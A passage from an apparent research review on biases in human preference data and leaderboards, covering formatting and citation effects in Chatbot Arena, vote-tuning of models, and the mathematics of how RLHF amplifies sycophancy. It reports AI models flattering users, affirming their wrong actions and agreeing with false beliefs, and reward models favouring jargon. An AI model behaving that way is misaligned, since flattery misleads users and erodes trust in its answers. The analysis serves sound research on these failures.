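| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
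| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The figures shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. A long answer usually has more headers, lists and bold text, so the data can't show exactly how much each feature contributes. Vocabulary variety, the share of different words in a moving 50-word window, is nearly unrelated to length. It may partly reflect technical or topic-specific terms.

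These effects are small for any one vote. An 11% increase in the odds turns an even contest into a 52.6% chance of winning. But a model that formats most of its answers heavily gains this advantage repeatedly, and a few points can change its rank a lot when many models have similar scores. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the live Compar:IA site, which adjusts for length and formatting, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to first in July 2026, while Mistral Medium fell from second to 28th.

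### Bias or quality

If style control removed a bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks, including difficult questions in science, mathematics and programming. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything.

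Formatting control lowered the correlation slightly on all seven benchmarks, but no drop was clearly larger than chance. Each benchmark covered between 10 and 38 of the arena's models, and the index didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, two of the models that moved furthest. The results therefore can't rule out that style control helps in some cases. They show that the raw votes carried information about capability, at least when averaged over thousands of questions.

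Style control could fail to help because good answers often look different from bad ones. Arena gives the example of a reasoning question where one model writes out its steps. Writing out the steps makes the answer longer and may also make it more likely to be right. If voters prefer the answer because it is right, controlling for length wrongly takes away some of the model's credit.

Formatting can also help readers directly. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn from teaching materials. In their own data, code blocks were associated with more wins on coding tasks and fewer on writing tasks. This suggests some voters reward formatting when it suits the task, although the researchers sorted tasks with a rough keyword method.

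Other results look more like bias. After full adjustment, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3.1% when they voted after a longer conversation. Voters may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of what the models can do. But voters choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in what they ask or how carefully they read.

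A randomised experiment could test whether formatting influences votes by showing people the same text with and without bold and checking whether the bold version wins more often. If it did, people might still disagree about whether that is a bias, since an answer that is easier to read is better in one respect. But the bold version would be no more accurate, because both make the same claims.

### Citations in Search Arena

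Citations are a part of an answer's presentation that readers can check. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a section to Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. Between March and May 2025, the section collected about 12,000 votes on answers from 13 models. Voters preferred answers with more citations.

To test whether the content of citations affected votes, the researchers had an AI model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page it cited. An answer with more citations that supported its claims was more likely to win, and so was one with more irrelevant citations, by nearly the same amount (Bradley-Terry coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273). For either kind, an advantage of one unit on the study's normalised scale corresponds to a 57% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

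The simplest explanation is that few voters opened the links, but voters could also be rewarding the extra information that answers with more citations may contain. The result shows that voters failed to reward good sourcing, not that they preferred false answers, since a claim can be true even when the cited page doesn't support it.

Miroyan and colleagues also put the same Google model into the ordinary arena with and without web search, hiding the search version's links so that voters saw no citations. Voters had no significant preference overall, but on requests to look up a fact they significantly preferred the version with search, probably because it gave more precise dates, names and figures. These details were presumably more accurate as well, but the researchers didn't check them.

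To test whether people were voting at random, three experts judged 100 of the contests. They agreed with the original user on 68% of the contests without a tie, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With at most 100 contests, the margin of error is at least nine percentage points. The 68% measures agreement rather than accuracy, because the experts, like the users, chose the answer they preferred, and they didn't know exactly what the user had wanted.

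### Predicting votes and predicting correctness

Companies can train a reward model on arena votes, or look for one that picks out correct answers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models against both standards, using a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. They measured how often the models matched people's choices in 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, and how often they ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one on questions that a program could check.

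The researchers then used nine reward models to train nine copies of a small Llama model. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 answers, and training pushed Llama towards the highest-scoring answer and away from one of the others. The researchers put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes on them.

Reward models' agreement with human choices predicted the trained models' arena scores better than their ability to pick correct answers did. The benchmark's best measures had a correlation of about 0.77 with those scores, though with only nine models the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The preference measures had an advantage because arena scores also come from human votes. When Frick and colleagues used style-controlled scores instead, the correlations for human preference fell slightly and those for correctness stayed the same.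 Because the experiment used votes as its outcome, it doesn't show which reward models led to correct answers. No later study appears to have repeated it with newer models and measured both popularity and correctness.

In the correctness test, a simple baseline that judged answers by their length picked the correct one 46% of the time, and 31% of the time on programming questions. Guessing would have been right half the time. Extra length was therefore no evidence of correctness on these questions, whereas voters in Search Arena tended to prefer the longer answer. Each pair of answers came from the same model, so the result doesn't show that models with longer answers are worse.

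### Tuning models for votes

A high place in the ranking brings publicity, so companies have a reason to build models that win votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions privately shortly before it released Llama 4. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

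Choosing the best score from many versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 scores is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so a company that tested 27 identical copies could expect a top score about 20 points too high. Real versions differ, so choosing among them also finds the one that voters like best.

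Arena has defended its testing by saying that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so companies can't predict the questions. New prompts limit memorisation, but a model can still get a lucky score or win votes with a style that voters like. Since September 2025, the site has labelled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its public release. Those later votes aren't subject to the same selection.

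Singh and colleagues also noted that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one available to the public. In the best-known example, from April 2025, Meta advertised a high arena score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different model. The episode is good evidence of tuning for votes, but it doesn't show whether the tuning made answers less accurate.

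Singh and colleagues tested that question more directly by training three versions of a model, with arena conversations making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data. On difficult arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on arena data made the answers much more appealing to the judge but did not improve the model's knowledge, and its accuracy on MMLU fell slightly.

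### Arena's factuality ranking

Arena still uses style control, although in August 2025 it made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for its search leaderboard because style seemed to affect votes differently there. In July 2026 it added an optional ranking that measures correctness directly. Arena takes a random sample of contests, extracts the claims that can be checked on the web, and has AI search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factuality contest. The ranking weights these results at 25% and human votes at 75%.

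Arena has checked more than two million claims in this way and estimates that 87% of those in ordinary chats were true. Models with higher preference scores tended to be more factual, but the correlation was weak. Most of the top-voted models lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight. OpenAI's and xAI's models generally rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's and Google's generally fell or stayed level.

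This is compatible with the correlation of 0.72 between Compar:IA's votes and the capability index, because the index and the factuality score measure different things. A benchmark gives credit for solving a hard problem, whereas the factuality score is the average truth of whatever claims a model makes. An answer with one true claim scores higher than an answer with nine true claims and one false one. A model that makes no checkable claims ties with a truthful rival and scores higher than one whose claims are mostly false. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that most of the weight stays on votes partly because a model could otherwise score well by saying nothing useful.

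## What annotators and users reward in AI answers

Arena scores show which models people prefer, but not whether people reward an answer for agreeing with the user. Researchers can test this by labeling whether each answer agrees with the user and checking which answers won, or by showing people answers that agree or disagree and comparing the ratings.

### Findings from 2023

The best-known early evidence comes from the same paper as the knuckle example. Sharma and colleagues took about 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful of two replies from Anthropic's models. They used GPT-4 to label how the answers in each pair differed on features such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a regression model to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding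 the others fixed. The model predicted about 71% of choices in pairs set aside for testing. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

The label for matching a user's belief applied whether or not the belief was correct, so the result mixes flattery with the ordinary preference for an answer that confirms something true.

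In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, also from 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo studied whether raters notice errors. Crowd workers scored answers for overall quality and marked specific faults, and factual errors lowered the overall scores too little. The researchers also had models write more or less assertively, and compared the crowd workers' error reports with those of more careful annotators. The crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. In the simple model of approval, confident wording raises raters' estimate of the probability that a false answer is true.

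The answers in both studies came from models that are now several generations old.

### Agreement in three preference datasets

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement. It covers HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries chose the best of four answers.

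An AI grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored the answers. It first picked out the claims in the user's message and labelled each one as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then placed each answer on a seven-step scale of agreeableness:

| Score | Type of answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strong challenge |
| 1 | Soft challenge |
| 2 | Clarifying questions |
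| 3 | Neutral |
| 4 | Omission of relevant concerns |
| 5 | Implicit validation |
| 6 | Explicit validation |

The warm answer about knuckles would score 6, and the polite correction 0 or 1. If S⁺ is the score of the answer that the rater preferred and S⁻ the score of the alternative, the study's main measure is the margin

$$P(S^+ > S^-) - P(S^+ < S^-)$$

A positive margin means the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one. The last column below is calculated from the others and leaves out ties.

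| Dataset | Comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin | Win rate of the more agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

Many margins are small because the two answers were equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, raters in the first two datasets chose it about three times in five. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.36 points, less than the 0.49 in the knuckle example.

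The margins also depend on what the user had claimed.

| User's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer by a large margin on valid claims and a small margin on invalid moral ones, which is roughly what we would expect if they mostly liked having true things confirmed. In Chatbot Arena, the margin was largest on invalid moral claims, where agreement is least appropriate. In Community Alignment, raters very slightly preferred the less agreeable answer on these claims.

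These results contradict the claim that people always prefer flattery, but they don't show that raters penalise it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also flagged answers that agreed when they should have corrected the user, and answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim. We can calculate from their figures how often an answer with one of these faults beat an answer without it.

| Dataset | Win rate of an answer that wrongly agreed | Win rate of an answer that wrongly challenged |
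|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

Raters penalised needless disagreement but not needless agreement. If they reliably favoured accuracy, both columns would be below 50%. The answers in a pair may differ in other ways, such as length or how well they complete the task, so the first column doesn't prove that wrong agreement itself attracted votes. Training a model on these choices would still do little to make it correct people.

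#### Explaining the differences between datasets

The voters had different relationships to the claims. Chatbot Arena's voters wrote the messages themselves, so they were often judging whether an answer should have agreed with them. HH-RLHF's crowd workers had instructions to choose as if they had written the request. Community Alignment was designed to study differing values, which may have led annotators to think less about which answer pleased them personally. Its small margin doesn't seem to be due to language, since it was +0.7% among the English-language comparisons.

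The preference for agreeable answers also varied with how open users seemed to disagreement. When Arena users had made only valid claims, the more agreeable answer's margin was +21.8% if they seemed closed to criticism and +13.4% if they seemed open to it. When users who seemed open had said something invalid, the margin was −3.5%, so they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The other two datasets had small positive margins in that case, so this reversal isn't general.

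The contrast on invalid moral claims calls for some caution. The grader classified each example by the user's worst claim, and an example could count under several kinds of content, so an "invalid moral" example may contain a moral opinion alongside a false factual claim. The study reports groups with more than 100 comparisons, and at that size a margin is uncertain by roughly ±14 points. Arena's +23.4% is too large to be due to chance alone, but Community Alignment's −2.3% may not differ from zero. Community Alignment's annotators also did not always resist agreement with invalid claims. Among its American annotators, the margin on examples with an invalid claim and factual content was +10.1%, based on 375 comparisons.

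#### Relying on an AI grader

The AI grader also labeled which of the users' claims were valid. If it reproduces a popular misconception, it will label a claim based on it valid and count agreement with that claim as appropriate. An independent answer key would catch these errors, but large preference datasets rarely have one.

Three of the researchers checked the grader on 299 answers. In 92% of cases, it matched their majority verdict on whether the answer agreed inappropriately. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged an answer that most of the researchers did not. It flagged 155 answers, compared with 131 for the human majority, so the raw sycophancy rates it produced are probably too high.

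Comparisons within a pair are safer because the same grader scored both answers. They could still be biased if the grader mistakes warmth for agreement, since people may vote for an answer because it is warm, whether or not it agrees. Preferences ran in the same direction in all three datasets when two other AI models did the grading, but AI models often make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did.

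The study audited the datasets without training a model on them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset that rewards agreement mostly for good reasons could still teach a model that agreement is generally rewarded. They separately found that the scoring rubrics of some AI judges can increase inappropriate agreement during training.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Annotators usually judge answers to someone else's problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines how people rate advice when they have a personal stake in it. It focuses on "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image rather than a factual claim.

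#### Checking the 49% figure

The paper reports that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is a difference of about 49 percentage points, not a relative increase of 49%. It covers three collections of messages:

| Messages | Rate at which models endorsed the user's action | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 48 points above the human rate | 39% |
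| 2,000 Reddit posts about conflicts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 51% | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts |
| 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions | 47% | None |

The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7, which is probably the source of the 49.

The relative increase was much larger for the requests for advice. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for each model, which work out to an average endorsement rate of about 87%, or 2.2 times the human rate.

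Those rates leave out answers that did not clearly endorse or reject the user's action. Such answers made up about two-thirds of the human replies and 57% to 86% of the AI replies, depending on the model. If we include them in the total, the models explicitly endorsed the action about 25% of the time and humans 12%. The models still endorsed users about twice as often, but the gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to 13.

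The human comparison also partly measures crowd approval. Most of the human advice was highly rated Reddit replies, and the verdict on each conflict came from the top comment. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used online workers' judgments of the conflicts instead. Neither baseline establishes whether someone behaved badly, and a moral question may not have an answer that everyone accepts.

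#### How people rated the advice

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person whom the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, and read one reply that either took their side or didn't. One of these two also varied how human-like the reply sounded, and the other varied whether the reply was labeled as coming from an AI or a person.

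In the third experiment, 800 participants each discussed a past conflict of their own with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed average ratings. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

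| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict, varying the style | Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
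| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher. They also came away more convinced that they were right, which makes their ratings a poor check on the advice, because someone persuaded by a bad answer has reason to rate it highly. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues also report how often participants in the live chats volunteered that the AI was objective or unbiased. They did so at rates of 7% for the sycophantic version and 8% for the other, which was not a significant difference.

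The experiments had no neutral version, so they can't separate a liking for approval from a dislike of criticism. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, the disapproving version may also have received some of its lower ratings because it was wrong. It criticised participants regardless of what they had done, and the researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous kinds of conflict.

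This objection is weaker for the imagined conflicts, where the unsympathetic reply agreed with the community's verdict and participants still preferred the sycophantic one. But those participants were only role-playing. Together, the three experiments are good evidence that people rate support above disapproval, and weaker evidence that they rate flattery above tactful correction.

People can prefer a flattering answer and still care about truth. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the responses, and every other value came up in fewer than a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, others wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views. The instructions record what came to mind in a short survey,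 not how people would choose between two answers.

### Whether raters have stable preferences

Some recorded choices may not reflect a lasting preference at all.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, choosing the better one and then explaining why. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They could no longer see the two answers side by side. Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people detected none. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments had found it with photographs of faces.

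One participant compared answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and chose one that mentioned the planet Venus. That answer was then swapped for one in which Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised the swapped answer as specific and accurate.

The experiment shows that asking annotators to explain their choices is a weak safeguard, because many can write a plausible explanation for choosing the answer they rejected. It doesn't show that 91% of preference data is wrong. Normal annotation doesn't involve swapping answers, and people may choose carefully and then forget which of two similar answers they chose. Some participants may also have noticed a swap without objecting, since 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation, including those who described it afterwards.

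Wu also found that participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. Suppose that every rater independently picks the more popular answer in a pair with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which equals 0.561 when q is about 0.67. On that assumption, one label identifies the more popular answer about two times in three. This concerns popularity rather than accuracy, and some pairs are surely easier than others, but it suggests that many individual labels could easily have gone the other way.

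#### Random errors in the labels

Random mistakes weaken a preference without reversing it. If a share ε of the labels flips at random, an answer that would have won a share p of the votes now wins

$$p(1-2\varepsilon) + \varepsilon$$

Flipping 10% of labels lowers a 62% win rate to 59.6% and the difference in Bradley-Terry scores from 0.49 to 0.39. More labels can compensate for this kind of noise as long as fewer than half of them flip.

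Wu measured the effect of wrong labels by training reward models on HH-RLHF data with some preference labels swapped at random. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average difference between the scores of chosen and rejected answers for a small model, while a larger model reached that point at 33%. The usual measure of quality, how often the reward model ranks a pair correctly, barely revealed the problem, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped.

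When Wu swapped half of the labels, so that they carried no information about preference, the correlation between answer length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Noisy labels can therefore lead a reward model to rely more on a superficial feature like length.

#### Inconsistent raters who lean one way

Errors that lean in one direction are harder to remove. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them by comparing the scores each person gave to identical or very similar material. They used two datasets: PRISM, which contains ratings of AI answers and also supplied the instructions above, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

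The researchers counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, as 19.9% of the PRISM pairs and 35.7% of the PluriHarms pairs did. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request in different words.

Some of the prompts in PluriHarms were only roughly alike, so a person could reasonably score them 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore examined three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning. The same person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

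The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also rated harm about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or harmless, on 18.6% of prompts. For example, if five people call a prompt harmless and four call it harmful, removing two inconsistent annotators from the five changes the verdict to harmful by four votes to three.

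The 18.6% shows that the verdicts depend on which raters are included. It doesn't show that the original verdicts were wrong, because PluriHarms has no answer key for harm and a consistent rater can be consistently mistaken. The scale may also create part of the pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle can vary in both directions. Removing inconsistent raters could then remove people with moderate views along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether filtering or reweighting annotators in this way would produce better reward models.

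## How a bias in the labels grows during training

Raters often prefer agreement only slightly, as the 59% win rates in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena show. A model trained on such choices may agree with users far more often than that, or hardly more than it did before training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically when training increases agreement with false beliefs.

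### Reweighting the base policy

The training objective described earlier, which maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, so answers with higher rewards become more likely and the rest become less likely. Dividing by $Z_x(\beta)$, the average of these multipliers under the base policy, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

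Suppose that 30% of the base policy's answers agree with the belief about knuckles and 70% correct it, and that every agreeing answer earns 0.5 points more reward than every correction. After training, the share of agreeing answers is

$$\frac{0.3\,e^{0.5\beta}}{0.3\,e^{0.5\beta} + 0.7}$$

| Optimization pressure (β) | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (no preference training) | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
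| 2 | 54% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 96% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.5-point lead for the agreeing answer means that about 62% of raters choose it. At β = 4, the trained model agrees more often than the raters chose agreement, because the objective doesn't limit it to their rate. If corrections had the 0.5-point lead instead, the same arithmetic would favour truth, and the share of agreeing answers would fall to about 5% at β = 4.

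Shapira and colleagues also note that the effect nearly disappears when the base policy is already very likely to give the right answer. If only 1% of its answers agree with the false belief, that share rises to about 7% at β = 4, which is a small change in percentage points but still a sevenfold increase.

### The covariance result

The same reasoning applies to any behaviour. Let g(x, y) measure the behaviour in an answer, for instance 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, or the number of headers it contains. The change that training causes in the average of g is

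$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

The covariance is positive when answers that show more of the behaviour tend to have larger multipliers. In the knuckle example at β = 1, it equals 0.3 × 0.7 × (e^0.5 − 1), or 0.136. Dividing by Z (1.195) gives 0.114, the rise from 30% to 41%.

Training can increase agreement even if the reward model doesn't reward agreement itself. If the reward model scores warmer answers higher, and the base policy's agreeing answers are usually the warmer ones, the covariance between agreement and reward is positive, and agreement increases along with warmth.

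When β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to 1 + βr, and the formula becomes simpler. For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, with p the share of base answers that have it,

$$\text{change} \approx \beta\, p(1-p) \times \text{reward tilt}$$

For agreement, the reward tilt is the average reward for answers that endorse the user's false belief minus the average reward for answers that correct it. With β = 0.1, the example gives 0.1 × 0.21 × 0.5, or about one percentage point. Under weak pressure, agreement with a false belief grows if the tilt is positive and shrinks if it is negative.

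### From raters' choices to reward tilt

The tilt comes from what raters chose when one answer agreed with the false belief and the other corrected it. For each such pair, take the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing answer, convert it to log-odds, and average over the pairs that the base policy would produce:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{1 - P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}\right]$$

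If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and there are unlimited comparisons, the tilt equals B. Shapira and colleagues suggest that B may be positive because raters find agreement more supportive or because they share the user's misconception.

When the Bradley-Terry model fits imperfectly, they prove a weaker guarantee:

$$\text{reward tilt} \geq B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

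Here ε is the average gap between the raters' true probabilities and the fitted ones, and all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 10% and ε is three percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.33. The tilt is then at least 0.17 when B is 0.5, but a B of 0.3 doesn't guarantee a positive tilt. The researchers construct a four-answer case where B is 0.32 and the tilt is −0.07.

#### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

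Agreement can win most comparisons without producing a positive tilt, because log-odds give heavy weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose that nine in ten of the agreeing answers about knuckles are pleasant and win 60% of their comparisons with corrections. The remaining tenth advise wearing splints for life and win 1%. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the average reward is higher for corrections.

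Very weak training would therefore make this model slightly less likely to agree, but stronger training would make it more likely to. At β = 1, the answers about splints have almost disappeared, the pleasant ones have become more common, and the share of agreeing answers has risen from 30% to 37%.

#### Rare answers with high rewards

The average reward predicts the effect of training poorly when β is large, because $e^{\beta r}$ grows so quickly with r. Suppose every correction earns 1 point, while 95% of agreeing answers earn nothing and 5% earn 3 points. Those 5% might contain a confident paragraph of invented anatomy that the reward model scores too highly. The tilt is −0.85, which strongly favours correction. Starting from 30%, agreement falls to 24% at β = 1. At β = 4 it rises to 98%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are then the ones that earn 3 points.

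Shapira and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which rare answers help. Agreement has the higher average reward, but strong training pressure favors correction because a few corrections are outstanding. An engineer who measures only the average bias in the reward, or who tests a model after light training, could miss either reversal.

### Tests on public reward models

The researchers tested how often the tilt is positive in practice by adding a user's opinion to questions about trivia and common misconceptions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. A language model answered each prompt 64 times with instructions to support the user and 64 times with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4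 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts, so training a model to maximise these rewards should make it less sycophantic on those prompts.

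The 30% to 40% figure is rough. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or emotional tone. One of their sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't a false belief. The reward models are also small, and the researchers point out that companies often use much larger ones.

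They next tested whether the sign of the tilt predicts how best-of-N sampling changes agreement with the user, using answers from a different language model. As N increased, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative tilt.

For best-of-N sampling, the covariance formula uses $U^{N-1}$ instead of the exponential, where U is the share of base answers that score no higher than the given answer. With N = 16, an answer that outscores 90% of base answers has a 21% chance of beating the other 15, while a median answer has a chance of about one in 33,000. Only the order of the rewards matters, so a tiny bonus for agreement can decide which answer is selected when the rewards are otherwise equal.

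The same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers, so we would expect some match between the two. The test is informative mainly because a tilt measured on answers written on request still predicted how the reward model chose among another model's ordinary answers. The test doesn't show that human raters caused the tilt.

#### Idealizations

The theorems assume unlimited preference data, a reward model that can give any score to any answer, and training that finds the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from limited data, and real training stops short of the optimum or exploits errors in the scores.

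The theory assumes that comparisons on one prompt don't affect the rewards for another, which leaves out one likely source of sycophancy. A real reward model generalizes across prompts, so the broad link between agreement and reward that Bhattacharjee and colleagues warned about could extend to prompts where the user is wrong. The tilt on false beliefs could then be positive even if raters always preferred the correction.

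### Reward models compared with people

A reward model can also differ from the people whose choices it learned from. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that the two versions in a pair differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models trained on the same public dataset.

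The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of the pairs. They differed most on jargon and vagueness, with mismatches on more than half of the pairs. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so the reward models tended to give higher scores for features that people, on average, mildly disliked.

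The training data offers a partial explanation. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. For list formatting, the figure was 65.5%. Jargon may have been more common in answers that were better for other reasons, and a reward model can learn to give higher scores to a feature that often appears in good answers, even if the feature doesn't make them better.

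Part of the exaggeration may also come from how the study counts preferences. A 54.4% win rate corresponds to a Bradley-Terry lead of only 0.18 points. But if two answers are equal except for jargon, a reward model that adds exactly 0.18 points for jargon scores the one with jargon higher every time. Even a model that fits the scores without error therefore turns people's slight preference into a consistent one in its rankings. Best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking, so it would pass on the full exaggeration.

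Sycophancy was an exception, because the reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, around half the time, though often in different pairs. Further training on examples that penalized sycophancy raised the models' disagreement with people from 40.6% to 44.4%, because they had already chosen the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. Three general-purpose AI models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Companies that replace human raters with AI judges could therefore introduce a bias that the people didn't have.

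These pairs tested flattery more than factual deference. In one example, the sycophantic version praises the user for asking an insightful question about exercise but makes no false claim. So the results don't contradict the positive tilts that Shapira and colleagues found on some false beliefs.

### Sycophancy without biased labels

Sycophancy may also have causes other than biased labels. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues added a wrong answer to factual questions and varied who was said to have given it. Models deferred to every type of source tested, not just the user, and were more likely to adopt the answer when the source's stated accuracy was higher. This suggests that models may treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight, which is a different fault from seeking approval. Preference training could still make sycophancy worse,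 since the covariance result holds regardless of why the base policy agrees.

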